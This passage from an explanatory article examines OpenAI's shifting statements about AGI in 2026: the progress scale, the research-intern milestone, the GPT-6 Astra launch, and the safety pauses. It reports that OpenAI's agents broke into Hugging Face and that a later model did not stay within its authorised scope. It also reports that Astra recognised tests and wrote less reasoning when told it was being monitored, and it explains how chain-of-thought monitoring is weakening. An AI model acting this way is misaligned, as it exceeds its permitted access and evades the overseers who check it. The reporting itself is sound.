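Robinson wanted AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields. He also wanted new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching, and he wanted it in place before anyone builds much more capable systems. He warned that OpenAI was "no place to grow artificial minds that could be smarter than we are". OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators, monitoring its models earlier in training, and pausing training or holding back models when it needed to slow down.

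He is one person, and he worked on safety, where belief in powerful AI has always been common. But he joined after the chant, the effigy and ChatGPT, and he left with much the same fear that Sutskever had expressed at the off-site. At least one newer employee had learned to take AGI seriously, and he thought his colleagues' confidence was the problem.

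## What do OpenAI's leaders and staff say about AGI now?

Robinson thought his colleagues were too confident that they could handle whatever problems came up. Around the same time, in September 2026, OpenAI's most senior people made public statements that were hard to reconcile. Brockman told reporters that the AGI era had begun, days after Altman had called AGI a marketing term. Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist in 2024, asked for extreme caution. By then OpenAI's research plan no longer depended on the term "AGI", which the company had spent two years replacing with levels and dates.

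### From a slogan to a schedule

In July 2024, two months after Leike told his former colleagues to learn to feel the AGI, OpenAI presented a five-level scale of progress at an all-staff meeting. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, relayed Bloomberg's description of it:

1. Chatbots
2. Systems that solve problems at a human level
3. Agents that can take actions
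4. AI that can help with invention
5. AI that can do the work of an entire organisation

Executives told staff that OpenAI was at Level 1 and close to Level 2, meaning the ability to solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools. The company released o1, its first reasoning model, two months later, so the executives probably had a particular system in mind.

AGI isn't on the list. Goldman wondered whether it was Level 4, Level 5 or something beyond, and whether OpenAI had dropped the term because it alarmed people. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to be vague. At the time, its board decided when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence excluded any system that qualified. If OpenAI had written "AGI" beside Level 4, Microsoft could have worked out roughly when it would lose access to new models.

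The scale also measures something different from the Charter's definition, which depends on how much paid work a system does better than people. Each level is a kind of work, and a system might help with an invention but still fail at problems a clever teenager could solve. Researchers at Google DeepMind had published a rival scale in 2023 that ranks systems from "emerging" to "superhuman" by how well they perform compared with humans. They rated every general system of the time "emerging", the lowest level.

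In January 2025, Altman wrote on his personal blog that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" and was starting to aim beyond AGI at superintelligence. Sutskever had told Musk in 2017 that OpenAI was missing several key ideas, so Altman was in effect saying that the company had now found them. Outsiders could not check this, and the words "traditionally understood" left him room to argue about what AGI had meant. He also had a reason to sound sure, since OpenAI had said less than two weeks earlier, in a post defending its planned restructuring, that it needed to raise more capital than it had imagined.

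On a livestream in October 2025, Altman said it was plausible that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), he called these goals the "core thrust of our research program".

These goals differ from the 2020 staff vote, which committed nobody to anything. OpenAI can use a goal set for a particular month to decide which projects get chips, and outsiders will notice if it misses the goal. The goals also cover one occupation, AI research, instead of most paid work. OpenAI says it chose AI research because automating it would make advanced AI cheaper and could help with alignment and with defences against dangerous AI. This could also lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which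 then helps to build the next version.

OpenAI declared the first goal met on September 6, 2026, "according to our measurements". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a "research intern" as a program that does clearly specified research jobs under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The evidence is mostly about how heavily the staff use coding agents, which are AI programs that write and run code on their own. By mid-August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the median researcher who used them was consuming more than $600 worth of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. The median comes to about $150,000 over 250 working days. The computing costs OpenAI less than its list price, but it could have sold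 that capacity, so these figures are decent evidence that the company takes the goal seriously.

They are weaker evidence that the intern exists. The agents logged 3.1 working days for every eight hours of human work, whereas in June they had logged less time than the humans. But an agent can work for a day without making progress. More than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to step in, and the agents rarely did high-level planning. A human intern also needs help and doesn't choose the research programme, so OpenAI's claim may well be true on its own definition. The company wrote that definition, collected the data and announced the result, although it sorted the agents' work with a framework from Epoch AI, an outside research group. A system that needs this much supervision is some way from the "highly autonomous" systems in the Charter.

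### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Three days before that announcement, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its strongest public model. At the press briefing, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". He then said it was not unreasonable to feel that the AGI era had begun, and that people might look back on Astra as the model that marked it. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI had reached AGI, he said that personally he thought it had, according to ynet's *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת*. But Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* pointed out that the company made no such formal claim in its launch materials.

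Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* set this beside Altman's remark, days earlier, that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" and at best "an irrelevant marketing term". The two men may disagree less than the quotations suggest. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman accepted the Charter's definition but said arguing over whether a system exactly meets it can distract people from the magnitude of what is happening. Brockman likewise described a feeling and guessed how historians will see it, but he gave no test for AGI.

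Another reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term and that OpenAI had nothing to lose by using it.

The change in the contract supports Siegler's view. In 2024, a declaration of AGI would have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's newest technology, so neither company could use the word casually. By September 2026, Brockman could say at a product launch that AGI had arrived without changing anyone's rights, so his statement is weaker evidence than it would have been two years earlier. He may still have been sincere, because he has been saying that AGI is near since at least 2018. People who think the belief is religious will like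 his use of "spiritual", but he may only have meant that AGI is now an ideal and no longer a legal category.

Astra's test results are a better guide to whether he was right. On OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well a model operates a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. Astra scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows. The last score is hard to reconcile with outperforming humans at most valuable work, unless people do as badly on the same test.

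The most disputed score came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small game worlds that a player must work out without instructions. Humans solve essentially all of them. Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its own reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% under the standard conditions that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, uses to compare companies. ARC Prize said the higher score wasn't proof of AGI because the game worlds are closed and rule-bound in a way the real world isn't, an objection that could also have been made to the Dota program in 2017.

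Brockman's belief in AGI has also affected OpenAI's products. In his 2026 interview with Kantrowitz, he explained why the company had shut down video generation, one of its best-known products. He said the models behind Sora were "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT series, that OpenAI couldn't pursue both, and that he was counting on the GPT series to reach AGI. Simo gave no example of a popular product that OpenAI gave up for the sake of AGI, and Sora comes close to being one. But Brockman also said that OpenAI didn't have enough computing power for its top two priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems for its users, so the company might have dropped Sora even if it had no interest in AGI.

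### Changes to the mission

In the same interview, Brockman spoke of "OpenAI's mission of delivering AGI to the world", though the official mission doesn't require OpenAI to build AGI itself. He was talking off the cuff, so the difference may mean little. But the staff who threatened to leave in 2023 also assumed that the mission depends on the people at OpenAI.

OpenAI's written mission has changed too. American nonprofits have to describe their mission in an annual tax filing. For 2023, OpenAI described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". For 2024, it used the familiar sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity, which doesn't include "safely" or mention financial return.

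The removal of the words about financial return matters more than the removal of "safely", which critics have concentrated on. OpenAI has lifted the cap on investors' returns, so the first removal reflects a real change. The new wording is the Charter's mission sentence, which never included "safely", and the Charter goes on to commit OpenAI to safe AGI. Altman's April 2026 principles kept the mission sentence unchanged.

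OpenAI has since interpreted that sentence in *Research acceleration*, which says that for AGI to benefit all of humanity, "it must be democratically governed", and that this requires an informed public debate. OpenAI's view of who should decide has changed a lot since 2017, when its founders expected to prevent an AGI dictatorship through an agreement among a few shareholders. But the public still depends on the laboratories for its information. OpenAI partly acknowledged this when it called for AI companies to be legally required to disclose their progress towards self-improving AI.

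OpenAI also closed its Mission Alignment team in early 2026. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has closed such a team because it spread the work among other teams or because it stopped caring about the work. But this was the third such closure in under two years, after those of the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams. An ordinary reorganisation or a departure could explain any one of them, but it is harder to explain all three that way.

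### Pachocki's warning

Pachocki published an essay called *An Alien Mind* on the same day that OpenAI declared its research intern finished. It begins with a night in mid-2023, when a project called RLSlow produced its first results and he and his colleagues stayed in the office until morning. According to the summary in Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), he was taking in the fact that he would live to see machines more intelligent than himself, rather than thinking about products or test scores. Sutskever was telling new researchers about the bunker that same summer.

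Pachocki concluded that the moment "calls for extreme caution". He wrote that nobody was prepared for machine intelligence to keep rising rapidly, and that he expected and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until laboratories agreed on shared safety standards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*.

He gave a technical reason. OpenAI's main bet for keeping its models under control is to monitor the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out while it works. The company's evaluations suggest that this monitoring is becoming less reliable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with conversation and tool use, they are getting better at manipulating what they write, and stronger models can do more of their thinking without writing it down.

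A hostile critic in Huxiu found two contradictions in the essay. Pachocki admits that researchers can see less and less of what their models are thinking, but proposes to build an automated AI researcher to work on alignment, whose thinking would be just as hard to see. He also calls for a slowdown, but says the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly is to defend against other people's dangerous AI. The critic predicted that OpenAI would act only on the case for training quickly.

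The first objection can be partly answered, because people can use a result from an AI they don't trust if they can check it themselves, as with a mathematical proof. Alignment research is a bad place to rely on this, because the hard part is knowing whether a method has worked. The second contradiction is real and goes back at least to Brockman's 2018 email to Musk, which combined a plan to grow quickly with a promise not to race. The critic advised China to keep its pace, and so had an interest in finding the case for slowing down weak.

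Some staff are less worried than Pachocki. In November 2026, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity argued in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* that the debate about recursive self-improvement had become "dramatically oversimplified". Researchers have long used AI to improve AI, and the employee feared that frightened governments would ban progress in fields such as biomedicine. But the employee also wanted laws worldwide to stop companies from letting AI control the development of its successors without real human oversight.

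### What the pauses cost

Some OpenAI employees signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, two months before Altman endorsed a similar appeal from Amodei. Signing a letter is easy, as the staff letter of 2023 showed, and much easier than halting work.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after its agents broke into Hugging Face that month. Brockman later said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. In September, OpenAI again stopped training and testing its most capable models. At the end of that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October, because the model didn't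 reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

If the report is accurate, shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence so far that OpenAI will give up money for safety, because customers would soon have been paying for it. Holding back GPT-2 in 2019 lost the company no revenue. The training pauses are harder to interpret, because a company whose software has broken into somebody else's systems has legal and commercial reasons to stop for a while, whatever it thinks about AGI. Altman told Fortune that the incident was OpenAI's biggest wake-up call. OpenAI also launched Astra between the two pauses.

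That launch is the critics' main evidence. Rodriguez (2026) said in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that outside testers found Astra could tell it was in a test around half the time. When the testers told it that someone was reading its chain of thought, it wrote down much less. By her account, they told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

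Astra had looked excellent in OpenAI's own tests. In cases where a model might go beyond its assigned target, the previous model had done so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did, ynet reported. A model could get that score by learning to respect limits or by learning to recognise tests. Sutskever burned the effigy to prepare OpenAI's leaders for roughly this problem. Nobody has shown that Astra hides a bad goal, but the signs were ambiguous when the leaders went ahead. The company limited Astra's most dangerous hacking abilities to a small group of vetted users.

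Pachocki said at Astra's launch that OpenAI had to be willing to "slow down or withhold further scaling" when it lacked confidence in safety, and that it would not accept a loss of monitoring "beyond a certain level". Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*, which carried the remark, did not specify that level.

Rodriguez attributes the gap between words and actions to competition. Each week that one company waits, its rivals can take its customers, investors and researchers, so nobody wants to be the first to wait. OpenAI made competition a factor in its own rules in 2025, when it updated its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

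Others doubt that the fear is sincere or that it matters. rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, points out that the heads of the leading companies signed a statement about the risk of extinction in 2023 and then sped up. After they endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, they kept releasing stronger models. rahulxyz advises people to ignore whatever the laboratories say about risk. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes sceptics who see the calls for rules as an attempt to get regulation that suits the established companies. Catherine Flick, an AI ethicist at the University of Staffordshire, told Fast Company that OpenAI had embraced a "growth at all costs kind of mantra".

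The companies' record of releasing models is a good reason not to rely on their promises, but it doesn't show what their leaders believe. Someone who sincerely accepted the argument for racing would also sign warnings and keep releasing models.

### Limits on superintelligence

In the most recent statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), Altman and Brockman propose a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They want limits that could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, with developers showing that they have adequate safeguards before each new threshold. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) quotes them as saying that they "would rather never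 build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

The Charter contains no such commitment. Its stop-and-assist clause applies when another project is ahead, while this statement would also bind OpenAI when it is in the lead. However, OpenAI made the Charter's promise alone, and the new limits depend on other laboratories accepting common standards. In 2017 the founders feared that one person would control AGI, but Altman and Brockman now fear that nobody will control it.

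Adler was concerned that OpenAI's main goal was to build something it said nobody should deploy yet. His objection still partly applies. Altman and Brockman have named a condition under which they would not build superintelligence, but in the same essay they call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI."

To set the thresholds, they suggest starting with a number called perplexity, alongside other tests. It is a version of the loss that OpenAI's researchers measured in their scaling laws. If a model's average loss per word is L, its perplexity is

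P = e^L

A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model's uncertainty about the next word equals that of a choice among about seven equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

As with the loss in 2020, nobody knows which value would mark a model as dangerously capable. According to TechCrunch's reporting, relayed in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki also concedes that values are hard to compare between laboratories and that perplexity misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning, which is how OpenAI's models have improved since o1. OpenAI published its own figures over time to help establish a common yardstick, but outsiders can't verify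 them because they come from internal code. The essay also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

OpenAI also had competitive reasons to publish when it did. The essay came out a few hours after Amodei presented proposals for laws on the pace of AI development. OpenAI argued that shared standards would let a careful company stop without falling behind its competitors. It cited its own September pause, which it said had come at a "real competitive cost". Anthropic said it had delayed early training of its new models by six weeks, and that the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

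Altman appeared to know that the position didn't fit his reputation. "I love technological acceleration, but I love people more," he wrote on X, adding that it wasn't a natural position for him to be excited about. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that he had told The New York Times on November 18 that he and Brockman agreed handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea", though they differed over the risks and safeguards.

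On December 1, the day after the essay, Altman spoke at a conference held by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, which was announcing a larger partnership with OpenAI. He said that progress would speed up again in 2027 and that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). He could mean both statements if the limit lies somewhere beyond those models. In his post on X, he wrote that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people it was comfortable with AI becoming.
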